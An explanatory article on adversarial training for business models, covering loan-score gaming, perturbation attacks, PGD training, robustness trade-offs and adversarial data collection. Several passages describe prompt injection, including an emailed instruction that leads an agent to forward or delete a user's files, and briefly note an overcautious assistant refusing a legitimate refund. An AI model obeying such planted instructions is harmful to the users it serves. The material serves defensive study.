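# Adversarial training: hardening business machine-learning models with attacks and hard scenarios

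## What adversarial training is and where businesses use it

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to fool. Developers collect or compute inputs that the model gets wrong, pair each one with the correct response, and train the model on them alongside its ordinary data. It matters to businesses because many of their models, such as those that score loan applications or flag suspicious payments, take inputs from people who may gain from a wrong answer.

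A person applies for a loan on a lender's website, entering their income, existing debts and the purpose of the loan. A model scores the application, and the score falls just short of approval. The applicant raises the stated income a little, leaves out a debt and resubmits, and keeps changing the entries until the model approves the loan, even though their ability to repay hasn't changed.

Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, found much the same routine in the records of a large European bank, except that loan officers, who earned a bonus on loan volume, did the adjusting. In one application from May 2009, an officer entered a monthly income of €1,900 and liabilities of €23,000, and the system rejected it. With an income of €1,950 and liabilities of €10,000, the application passed. The officer then corrected the liabilities to €19,000,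 got another failing score, changed them back to €10,000 and booked the loan. Officers requested 442,255 scores for 242,011 applications. Some of the repeats must have been honest corrections, but these alone are unlikely to explain why a rise of one standard deviation in the number of attempts went with a default rate 10 to 15% higher, after controls for the loan, the customer and the officer.

### Why good accuracy can mislead

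A scoring model learns from training data on past loans. Each record contains the entries on the application and a label for whether the borrower repaid. The model makes a prediction for each loan, and a formula called the loss measures how far the prediction is from the label. Training adjusts the model's internal parameters to reduce the average loss. The trained model divides all possible applications into those it approves and those it rejects, and the line between the two groups is its decision boundary.

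Developers usually test the trained model on loans that they kept out of training. The share of these unaltered inputs that the model gets right is its clean accuracy. Because this is an average over the applications that happen to arrive, it may not show how the model handles an applicant who is deliberately looking for the boundary between rejection and approval. That applicant starts with a rejected application and changes it towards the nearest one the model would approve, perhaps into a region where the model had little training data and the boundary could as easily have been elsewhere.

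Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, tested attacks on credit-scoring models using about 396,000 loans from Lending Club, an American online lender. The attack algorithms could alter only mutable features, meaning input fields that an applicant or attacker can change, such as annual income, the ratio of debt to income and the stated purpose of the loan. One algorithm looks for the smallest change that makes the model classify an application differently. Under that attack, the accuracy of a transformer, a type of neural network, fell from 0.824 to 0.774. The share of defaulting loans that it caught fell much further, from 0.759 to 0.505, so the share it missed roughly doubled. Accuracy fell less because borrowers had repaid about four in five of the loans, and the model's results on those did not change. The researchers call their attacks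 stylised. The algorithm could inspect the model's internals, and no one checked the altered incomes against payslips. The figures therefore show how weak the model is at its weakest points, not how much money real applicants would extract.

An altered application of this sort is an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed or written on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Adversarial training adds it to the training data with the correct label, here "will default". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the standard procedure, in which developers generate new examples throughout training. The aim is to minimise the worst loss that any permitted change to an input can cause. Keeping the "will default" label assumes that the change affected only the application form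 and not the borrower. An applicant who really pays off a debt has become a better risk, and a model that learned to disregard the repayment would be making a new mistake.

### Computed changes, written attacks and hard scenarios

Developers with access to a model's internals can compute adversarial examples. Training uses derivatives of the loss with respect to the model's parameters. An attack program instead uses derivatives with respect to the input, and changes each field slightly in the direction that raises the loss. This change is called a computed perturbation. The technique suits numeric inputs, such as pixel values or incomes.

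Small alterations are harder to make to text, because there is no point halfway between two words and the altered sentence still has to make sense. Attacks on language models (models that learn from large bodies of text to produce text of their own) also need not be small alterations. Such a model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents as one run of text. In prompt injection, an attacker adds an instruction to that text to override those of the developer or user. The injection is indirect when the instruction sits in material that the model reads, such as an email. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) observe in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of two decades of research, that attacks of this kind depend on content, tools and the course of an interaction, so a numerical limit on the size of a change does not describe them well. People often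 write these attacks by hand during red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its failures.

Hard scenarios are realistic cases that a model tends to fail, whether or not anyone intends harm. A self-employed applicant may have irregular income, or a customer may describe two orders in one message and want a refund on only one. Much of the research literature leaves out innocent cases like these. Tekeste and colleagues reserve the word robustness for resistance to a malicious adversary, and Vassilev and colleagues likewise exclude ordinary inaccuracy. That is reasonable for a taxonomy of attacks, but a company that trains a model has less reason to separate malicious inputs from innocent ones, since in each case it finds a failing input, attaches the correct response and trains on the pair.

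However, the damage can differ. Niewzwaag and colleagues also corrupted application fields at random, pushing some to extreme values, to simulate both bad data and crude manipulation. The share of defaults the transformer caught fell slightly, from 0.759 to 0.739. The share of repaid loans it recognised fell more, from 0.840 to 0.808, so a lender using it would have turned away more good customers.

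### Threat models

Calling a model robust means little without specifying the attack. A threat model defines what an attacker can change, know and try, and what counts as a successful attack.

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's goal and by when the attack happens. Integrity attacks make a system produce the output the attacker wants, availability attacks keep others from using it, and privacy attacks extract confidential information. Evasion attacks feed a misleading input to a finished model, while poisoning attacks tamper with the training data or the model before it is finished. Poisoning largely calls for defences other than adversarial training, such as control over where the data come from, so it is set aside here.

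A threat model usually sets a numerical limit on how much an attacker can change an input, called the perturbation budget and written ε. In work on images, researchers choose ε so that a person would not notice the difference. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that this makes little sense for business data. Their example is a fraud detector with two inputs, the amount of a transaction and the device that sent it. It is hard to say whether a change from $200 to $201, or from an Android phone to an iPhone, is imperceptible. A thief who gets a $2,000 transaction past the detector also has no reason to care whether a person would notice the change.

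They propose to count cost instead. Where x is the original input and x′ the altered one, the usual condition is that the distance between them stays within the budget, ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. Kireev and colleagues replace it with c(x, x′) ≤ ε, where c is what the attacker must spend to turn one into the other. Raising a field may cost more than lowering it, and the costs of changing several fields can add up. They also allow for the fact that some attacks pay better than others. If g(x′) is the gain from a successful attack, its utility is

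u = g(x′) − c(x, x′),

and the attacker proceeds only when u reaches some chosen margin. The defender never sees the attacker's accounts, but a lower bound on the costs is enough, because a model that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one who must pay more for the same changes. This seems right as far as it goes. Someone at the lender must still put a price on a forged payslip, and revise it when forgery gets cheaper.

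Attacks range from white-box, in which the attacker knows everything about the model, to black-box, in which the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren and colleagues, 2020) describes a field experiment in Kenya that gives some idea of how much knowledge of a model helps ordinary people. Its 1,557 research subjects received an app that imitated digital-credit apps by collecting data on how each person used their phone and basing cash payments on it. According to *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021), participants who could see the weights in the decision rule tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, though with wide variation, while those who couldn't see them often failed to do even that. Secrecy therefore seems to have helped, but it should help less where an attacker gets unlimited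 attempts, as the bank's loan officers did.

The last distinction is between static and adaptive attacks. A static attack is fixed in advance. An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence or improves through repeated queries to the model, as the loan officers' method did. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still gets right under a stated attack, and it can be high against a static attack but low against an adaptive one. Some studies instead report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the goal. To see whether a model has learned more than the attacks in its training, testers use a held-out attack, a type excluded from training.

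### Four business uses

Credit and fraud scoring models face attackers with a direct financial motive, including applicants, thieves, and sometimes the lender's own staff. They can change what they report about themselves, but seldom the records a credit bureau holds. Ambrose, Conklin and Yoshida (2015) found that American mortgage borrowers who could have verified their income but chose not to were more likely to exaggerate it. *Alternative Facts in Peer-to-Peer Loans?* (2019) found that signs of inaccurate reporting predicted default in the online loans it studied, and that the interest rates charged did not cover the added risk. In *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) estimated that loan officers' incentives affected the European bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. A model that is too strict will also refuse honest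 customers.

Intrusion detection means watching a company's network for signs of a break-in. Attackers can shape their traffic, but it must remain valid and still carry out the attack. Vassilev and colleagues report that attack methods developed for images often produce examples that could not exist as real traffic. A missed attack may expose the whole network, and false alarms use up analysts' time, so the detector needs low rates of both errors.

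Real attackers may not use computation to create adversarial examples. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which are fake websites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by simple means such as cropping, masking and blurring. Businesses therefore have reason to train on observed tricks as well as computed ones. Because the sample included only uncertain cases, it would have missed any attack that left the detector confident in a wrong answer.

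Customer-service assistants are language models that answer questions and may also look up orders or issue refunds. Anyone who can open the chat window can attack one, and the attacker writes everything on the customer's side of the conversation. The attacker may want a refund that company policy forbids, another customer's details, or the developer's confidential instructions. A failure loses the company money or customers' trust. Many difficult conversations involve no attacker, and an overly cautious assistant that refuses a legitimate refund has also failed.

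An agent that reads email and files is a language model with tools that let it act, for example by sending a message, moving a document or running a program. In an attack called indirect prompt injection, the attacker may not need access to the agent. Emailing the user a planted instruction and waiting for the agent to open it can be enough. The victim is the user who gave the agent its task. The attacker may control only one message among hundreds, but if the attack works, the agent may forward private files to a stranger or delete them. Vassilev and colleagues therefore list indirect prompt injection under integrity, availability and privacy. An agent that ignored its inbox would avoid these attacks but fail at tasks that involve email, so researchers also measure benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks an agent completes when it is not under attack.

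### From spam filters to agents

Serious research on evasion began with spam. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and Lowd and Meek, showed that senders could get past simple linear filters with modest changes to a message. Tekeste and colleagues make the fair complaint that many later surveys date the field from 2014, when the vulnerability of image-recognition networks became widely known. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues and, independently, Biggio and colleagues worked out how to compute adversarial examples from a model's gradients, the derivatives described above. The changes to an image could be too slight for a person to see. Goodfellow and colleagues then found a much faster way to compute adversarial examples and introduced adversarial training as a defence. Madry and colleagues strengthened this defence in 2017 by using a more thorough attack.

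Many rival defences from those years failed against attacks designed specifically to defeat them. Vassilev and colleagues count adversarial training among three classes of defence that have proved resilient, though it takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. With the arrival of language models, an attacker might need only a plainly worded sentence instead of a computed, invisible change to an image. Once companies connected these models to documents and tools, that sentence could come from an outside source and trigger an action.

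## Training against computed worst-case inputs

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of adversarial training, to minimise the worst loss that a permitted change can cause, as a single formula:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, such as an image or the details of a payment, and y is its correct label. The model's parameters, also called weights, are θ. The attacker picks a change δ from the set S of permitted changes and adds it to the input. L is the loss on the changed input, and E is the average over the data. In most work on images, S contains every change that moves no single value by more than the perturbation budget ε.

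The inner maximum describes an attack on a model whose weights stay fixed. The outer minimum describes training, in which the developer looks for weights that keep even this worst loss low. Mądry and colleagues point out that a small enough worst loss on an input guarantees that no permitted change to it can fool the model, however the attacker found the change. The true maximum is hard to find because a neural network's loss rises and falls irregularly as the input changes. In practice, developers use an estimate, and the guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is.

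### A case small enough to solve by hand

For a linear model the worst case has an exact answer. Suppose a bank's fraud model uses three inputs, each on a scale from 0 to 1: the amount of a payment, the age of the account and the number of payments in the past hour. The model multiplies them by the weights 2, −1 and 0.5, adds the results, and flags the payment if the score is above zero. A thief's payment with the inputs (0.4, 0.3, 0.2) scores

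2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6,

and the model flags it.

Now suppose the thief can change each input by up to ε = 0.2, although some of these fields would be hard to change in reality. The thief lowers the two inputs with positive weights and raises the one with a negative weight. The inputs become (0.2, 0.5, 0), the score becomes 0.4 − 0.5 + 0 = −0.1, and the payment goes through. Each change lowers the score by ε times the absolute value of that input's weight, so the total fall is 0.2 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.7. Of the eight ways to move every input up or down by 0.2, only this one flips the decision.

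Random errors seldom line up like this, which is one reason a model can cope with noisy data and still do badly against an attacker. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used the same arithmetic in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) to explain why much larger models are vulnerable. With n inputs and weights of average size m, an attacker can shift the score by ε × m × n. When n is in the thousands, as it is for the pixels of an image, changes too small to notice individually can add up to a different answer. They tested a logistic regression model, which converts a linear score into a probability, on telling handwritten 3s from 7s. It misread 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of images after changes of up to 0.25 to each pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

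Logistic regression also shows what adversarial training does to the weights. Let s be the score, and let y be +1 for a fraudulent payment and −1 for an honest one. The ordinary loss is log(1 + e^(−ys)). The worst permitted change moves the score towards the wrong side by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, so the loss under attack is

log(1 + e^(−ys + ε‖w‖₁)).

For the thief's payment, the loss rises from 0.44 to 0.74. (Goodfellow and colleagues derive the same penalty, but their printed formula has the right sign only for cases labelled +1.) Minimising this loss penalises large weights, and a weight is worth keeping only if its input helps by more than an attacker can take away. The third input fails that test for this payment because it adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to the score, and the thief can remove exactly 0.1 by changing it.

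Developers have long penalised large weights for other reasons, often by adding a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. The adversarial penalty sits inside the logarithm and fades once the model classifies a case by a wide margin, whereas the ordinary penalty remains and can overstate what an attacker could do. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied the ordinary penalty to the first layer of a neural network, even a coefficient of 0.0025 stalled training, although the same kind of network trained well against attacks with ε = 0.25.

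### Finding the worst input for a neural network

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, extends the thief's reasoning to any model whose gradient one can compute. It takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient for each input, and the attack moves each input by ε in that direction. Against a linear model, no attack that changes each input by at most ε is more effective. But *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) shows that changing inputs in proportion to the gradient causes nearly the same error rate with less distortion, because it barely changes inputs whose weights are close to zero.

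FGSM only approximates the worst-case input for a neural network, because the slope of the loss may differ considerably between x and a point ε away. It was still useful in training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit-reading network on an equal mix of the ordinary loss and the loss under FGSM, computing new attacks as the weights changed. The network's error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained on random changes of the same size instead, the error rate stayed between 86% and 91%, because random changes mostly cancel out and seldom make an input harder.

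Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single large step with several small ones:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The attack begins at a random point within the budget. At each step the program computes the gradient at the current position xₜ and moves every input by a small amount α. The projection Π then pulls any input that has moved more than ε from its original value back to that limit. *Adversarial Training*, a survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), gives a version that also keeps every pixel between 0 and 1, so that the result is still a valid image. On the linear fraud model, PGD would reach the same answer as FGSM, given enough steps, because the slope is the same everywhere. On a neural network, PGD can correct its direction along the way and usually reaches a higher loss than FGSM.

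PGD could still stop at a minor peak and miss a much higher one. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of a handful of images. The runs ended at many separate peaks, but the loss was nearly the same at all of them, with no outliers. The researchers conjecture that an attacker who relies on gradients will not do much better than PGD. The results are encouraging, but they come from two image data sets, and the researchers accept that isolated higher peaks may exist where gradient methods rarely find them.

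### The training loop

Mądry and colleagues ran their main experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, birds and aeroplanes. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and they set ε to 8, about 3% of that range. The training program repeats these operations:

1. Take a small batch of training images with their labels.
2. Move each image to a random starting point within the budget.
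3. Hold the weights fixed and run seven PGD steps of size 2 on each image.
4. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the original labels.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce that loss, then start again with the next batch.

The attacks have to be new each time because every adjustment changes the model, so the previous worst input may no longer be the worst. The fifth operation adjusts the weights as though the altered images were fixed, even though changing the weights also changes which alteration is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is sufficiently smooth and the maximum is exact. Neural networks satisfy neither condition, but the loss under attack still fell steadily in the experiments.

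The trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, against 95.2% for the same network after ordinary training. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Attacks made without access to the network were less effective, with accuracy at 64.2% on adversarial examples computed on a separately trained copy and 86.0% on those computed on an ordinarily trained copy.

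Network size mattered more than in ordinary training. A boundary that keeps a safe distance from every training image has to bend more than one that only separates the classes, and a small network may not be able to represent it. Some of the small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class, even though they could learn the task from unaltered images.

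This loop trains only on altered images, so the developer has no direct way to say how much accuracy on unaltered ones is worth. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues proposed a method called TRADES, which separates the two aims. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of research on robustness, describes it as splitting the loss into a clean term and an adversarial term. In symbols, the loss for one input is

L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ in S of D( f(x), f(x + δ) ),

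where f(x) is the set of probabilities that the model assigns to the possible labels and D measures how much two such sets differ. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered input. The second doesn't use the correct label at all. It measures only how far an attacker can move the model's prediction, right or wrong, and the developer chooses β to set how much this stability counts.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of hardened image models, tests its entries with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Its TRADES entry has a clean accuracy of 84.92% and a robust accuracy of 53.08%. A model with the same network design, trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues, has a clean accuracy of 87.14% and a robust accuracy of 44.04%. The TRADES model's robust accuracy is therefore about nine points higher, and its clean accuracy about two points lower. However, *Auto-ART* also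 cites later work finding that TRADES produces gradient masking under some settings, meaning that the model's gradients don't help attacks that rely on them, even though the model may still be vulnerable.

### Cheaper training, and two ways it can go wrong

Each PGD step requires a forward and backward pass through the network, which is roughly as much computation as one weight update. Taking seven attack steps before every update therefore requires about eight times the usual computation, while taking one step only doubles it. Wong and colleagues revived one-step training in 2020 by starting the step from a random point. Their RobustBench entry has 83.34% clean accuracy and 43.21% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy is within a percentage point of that of the model trained with the full PGD method, even though its network is much smaller. Other researchers try to improve one-step training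 by choosing a better starting point. One approach that Zhao and colleagues describe starts from the perturbation computed for the same image in the previous epoch, or pass through the training data.

One-step training can also collapse, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. Robust accuracy under PGD drops towards zero, often within about an epoch, while accuracy under the one-step attack stays high. The network has learned a loss surface on which a single step of size ε doesn't reach an input that fools it, although other inputs within the budget still do. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same problem in 2017, when networks trained on FGSM with a large budget showed no resistance to PGD and did poorly on unaltered images.

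The danger of collapse grows with the budget. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares one-step training, with added noise, to ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-100, a version of the photograph task with 100 classes. Under AutoAttack, the one-step network kept 22.68% accuracy at ε = 8/255 and 10.30% at 16/255, while the ten-step network kept 23.78% and 10.93%. At 32/255, the one-step network fell to 0.00% and the ten-step network kept 4.13%. Adding a loss term intended to prevent the collapse raised the one-step network's accuracy to 3.46%. For small budgets, then, one-step training saves computation and loses little robustness, provided that someone checks the network against a multi-step attack during training, not only against the attack it trains on.

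Multi-step training has a slower problem called robust overfitting, in which the network keeps improving against attacks on its training images, but the improvement no longer carries over to new images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a network trained with ten-step PGD and tested with twenty-step PGD. After 100 epochs, the training schedule cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. Robust accuracy on test images jumped, then fell over the following epochs.

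The usual remedy is early stopping. The developer sets some images aside, attacks them after each epoch, and keeps the weights that classify them most accurately. The test has to use attacked images because accuracy on unaltered ones may not fall when accuracy under attack does. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that error on unaltered images levelled off while error under attack was still changing, and they used error under attack to decide when to stop. In 2020 Rice and colleagues applied early stopping to PGD training and reached 85.34% clean and 53.42% robust accuracy on RobustBench, slightly better than TRADES on both. Their network was larger, so the comparison isn't exact, but some of TRADES's apparent gain may have come from stopping at the right time.

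### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

All the hardened CIFAR-10 models described so far are less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove that this loss is unavoidable for some kinds of data. Their simplified example has two labels, +1 and −1. One strong input equals the correct label with probability p. Many weak inputs are each mostly noise but lean towards the correct label by a small amount η.

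With p = 0.9, η = 0.3 and 100 weak inputs, each with a standard deviation of 1, a model that uses only the strong input is right 90% of the time. A model that uses the sign of the weak inputs' average is right 99.87% of the time, because that average has a standard deviation of only 0.1 and a mean 0.3 on the correct side of zero.

An attacker with a budget of ε = 2η = 0.6 can shift each weak input from leaning 0.3 toward the correct class to leaning 0.3 toward the other. The weak inputs then look exactly like those of the opposite class, and the averaging model is right only 0.13% of the time. The strong input is either +1 or −1, and a change of 0.6 can't reverse its sign, so the simpler model stays at 90%. No model can have both the higher clean accuracy and the robustness. To do better than 90% on unaltered data, a model has to follow the weak inputs when they disagree with the strong one,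 and the attacker can create that disagreement in cases where the strong input is correct. With these numbers, a model with 99% clean accuracy can have a robust accuracy of at most 9%. The third input of the fraud model was a small example of the same problem, since it helps on ordinary payments but an attacker can cancel it.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) disputes the conclusion because, it argues, these altered inputs are not proper adversarial examples. If the strong input already points to the wrong label and the attacker reverses the weak ones too, all the evidence points to that label, and a model that follows the evidence has arguably made no mistake. This objection fails if the correct label survives the change, as it does in the fraud case, where a thief who imitates honest customers still takes the bank's money. The toy model may therefore describe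 business data better than it describes photographs.

For photographs, *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) disputes the trade-off more directly. It argues that in the standard image collections, pictures of different classes lie further apart than the attacker's budget can move them. A boundary that runs between the classes and keeps its distance from both could then be accurate and robust at once. The paper concludes that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to these tasks, which implies that training methods are responsible for it. Developers still have to work out how to train a network to find such a boundary. In at least one early case, adversarial training didn't reduce accuracy on unaltered images. The digit-reading network of Goodfellow and colleagues had an error rate of 0.84% on them after adversarial training, compared with 0.94% without it.

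That case is unusual. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 hardened models from RobustBench with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the hardened models' clean accuracy averaged 7.59 percentage points below that of ordinary models of the same or a similar design, and 12.01 points below that of the best ordinary model. The gap between matched designs was 17.47 points on CIFAR-100 and, with ε = 4/255, 8.52 points on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. About half of the matches across the study used a related design rather than an identical one. Counting only identical designs reduces the CIFAR-100 gap to 13.96 points and barely changes the other two. Bunzel suggests that a company might accept a two-point loss as an insurance premium, while a ten-point loss could make the model unusable. Papers on hardened models usually omit the ordinary model's accuracy, so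 a buyer can't tell how large the loss is.

### More data and larger models

The average includes many old models, and the newer ones lose less. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, 2023) reports that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44.04% with the method of Mądry and colleagues to 61.10% through TRADES, early stopping, more varied alterations of the training images and better network design. Larger gains came from additional training images. Gowal and colleagues trained the same type of network with and without them in 2020, so their two leaderboard entries are a fairly clean test of the effect.

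Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) went much further in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, adding 300 million synthetic images. Their larger model still led RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 in April 2026, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. A rival entry scored 75.28% under the standard test but 73.10% under an attack adapted to its design. In the network names below, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is the width.

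| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Gowal and colleagues, no added images | WideResNet-70-16 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Gowal and colleagues, added images | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, smaller model | WideResNet-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% |
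| Bartoldson and colleagues, larger model | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

In Gowal and colleagues' work, the added images raised clean accuracy by nearly six points and robust accuracy by nearly nine, which suggests that the trade-off between the two is not fixed. The model in the bottom row is only 1.1 points below the ordinary model in clean accuracy, but this understates the gap because the ordinary network is far smaller and had no synthetic images to learn from. The best ordinary model that Bunzel lists reaches 99.50%. The leading hardened model is still easy to fool by most commercial standards, since the attack succeeds on about one in five of the images it would otherwise get right. On the 100-class task, the best entry on RobustBench has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy.

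All these figures concern one narrow type of change. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues include a small demonstration in *RobustBench*, the software package behind the leaderboard, using 1,000 images under heavy simulated fog. The ordinary model classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three hardened models managed 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. They add that adversarial training helps on average across a wider range of image corruptions. Even so, a company that expected a model hardened against small pixel changes to cope better with fog would have been badly wrong in this test.

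A 2024 scaling study by Bartoldson and colleagues found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90% as models and training data grow, according to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025). Part of the reason is that some attacked images fool people too. The original label may no longer be correct for these images, so it's unclear what a model should answer.

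Zimmerli and colleagues tested whether simply training on more ordinary data makes models harder to fool. They compared 36 image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, and they list none of them as adversarially trained. Unlike the attacks above, theirs had no limit on the size of a change and used no knowledge of the model. They consisted of colour shifts, geometric patterns laid over the picture, altered objects, blur and other corruptions, and artistic renderings. The results are reported as attack success rates, here the share of images classified correctly before the change that the model gets wrong after it.

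The attack success rate fell much more with model size than with the amount of training data. When the two were separated, a tenfold increase in model size accounted for a fall of 12.53 percentage points, and a tenfold increase in training images for only 0.46. Without that separation, each tenfold increase in images went with a fall of 3.16 points, because models trained on more data also tend to be larger. Over the whole range from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, the estimated fall is about 2 points with model size taken into account and about 13 without. The split between data and size can't be very precise with 36 models of many designs. The lowest rate, 10.3%, belonged to DINOv2-G, a large model trained on 142 million carefully selected images, and models trained on about 155 times as many did no better. Data quality therefore probably matters a good deal, although the study did not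 vary it separately.

The same researchers also tried a simple form of adversarial training. They took ResNet50, an older and smaller network that was among the easiest to fool, and trained it further on images, half of which had geometric patterns laid over them. On a test with ten easily distinguished classes, the retrained network came close to the accuracy of six human participants, who stayed above 93% even under the heaviest patterns. The protection extended to patterns with shapes, scales or rotations that weren't in the training images, but not to patterns in new colours.

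## Collecting hard and misleading scenarios for training

An attack program can compute a worst-case input only if it has numbers to change and a limit on how much to change them. No such limit describes a customer who misremembers the returns policy, or an order database that stops responding halfway through a refund. Developers have to find cases like these in their own records, pay people to write them, or build a simulation that produces them. They also need a correct response for each case. An image altered by an attack keeps its original label, but someone has to decide the right answer to a newly written complaint.

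### Mining the model's own errors

Hard cases are easiest to collect from a model's past mistakes. A lender can compare old credit decisions with repayment records, and a support team can collect the conversations that customers asked a manager to review. Near-misses, which the model got right by a narrow margin, are also useful because a slightly different customer might have received the wrong answer.

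A search for a model's errors also turns up mistakes in the records. Suppose a company has 10,000 cases with yes-or-no labels, 2% of the labels are wrong, and its model finds the true answer 95% of the time. The model makes 490 real errors on the 9,800 correctly labelled cases. It also finds the true answer in 190 of the 200 mislabelled cases, but these look like errors because the model disagrees with the record. The list of apparent errors therefore has 680 entries, 28% of them with wrong labels. If the model's accuracy improves to 99%, the list shrinks to 296 entries, two-thirds of them with wrong labels. Training on the unchecked list would teach the model to repeat clerical mistakes. To catch them, a second person can label each listed case without seeing the original label, a check that matters more as the model improves.

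Software can automatically detect when an agent makes an invalid tool call, so developers can turn these errors into training cases during training. According to *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026), small models often respond to a failed call by making another invalid one. The paper's method takes each failed attempt, adds an explanation of the error from a second model, and has the agent try several times to recover. The cases therefore come from the agent's current mistakes, much as Mądry and colleagues recomputed their attacks after every update. On a test of tool use over several turns, the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small language model, rose modestly from 42.75% to 46.75%.

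### People who write cases to fool the model

Error mining finds only failures a company has already encountered, but people can write new cases that expose others. In dynamic adversarial data collection, a worker writes a case, sees the model's answer at once, and keeps trying until the model fails on a case that a person would get right. Other workers check the label. Developers then train the model on the new cases, and workers attack the updated version in the next round.

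Nie and colleagues collected the Adversarial NLI data set this way over three rounds in 2020. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a passage. Dynabench, a platform that Kiela and colleagues described in 2021, gives workers an interface for such attacks. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) report that extra rounds of Adversarial NLI data improved models on adversarial cases, and that mixing original and adversarial training data also improved them on the original tests. They ran their own randomised experiment to test whether adversarial data helps more widely.

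Kaushik and colleagues had workers read the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles and write questions with answers in the text. They assigned each worker at random to one of three groups. Workers in two groups earned a $0.15 bonus for every question that fooled a language model, BERT for one group and ELECTRA for the other. The third group wrote ordinary questions without seeing a model. In all, 741 people wrote more than 150,000 questions about the same set of 10,000 passages. The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of adversarial and ordinary questions, about 11,300 of each in the BERT comparison.

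On adversarial tests from earlier work, models usually did better after training on the adversarial questions than on ordinary ones. RoBERTa, which no worker had attacked, answered 21.9% of the questions in one such test exactly right after training on questions that had fooled BERT, and 12.8% after training on ordinary questions. On twelve question collections from other sources, ordinary questions were mostly the better training data. BERT did significantly better on nine of the twelve after training on ordinary questions, and by more than ten points on six. On biomedical questions, for example, it scored 35.1% after ordinary training and 23.5% after training on the questions that had fooled it.

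The bonus probably explains much of this. BERT seems to have been good at questions about dates, so workers who wanted to fool it had little reason to write them. In samples of 1,130 questions, 148 of the ordinary ones began with "when", compared with 50 of those that fooled BERT. A model trained on the questions that fooled BERT therefore has few examples about dates to learn from. The adversarial questions also required more reasoning with numbers, and models trained on them often did better on DROP, an outside collection that tests this skill and was also built adversarially.

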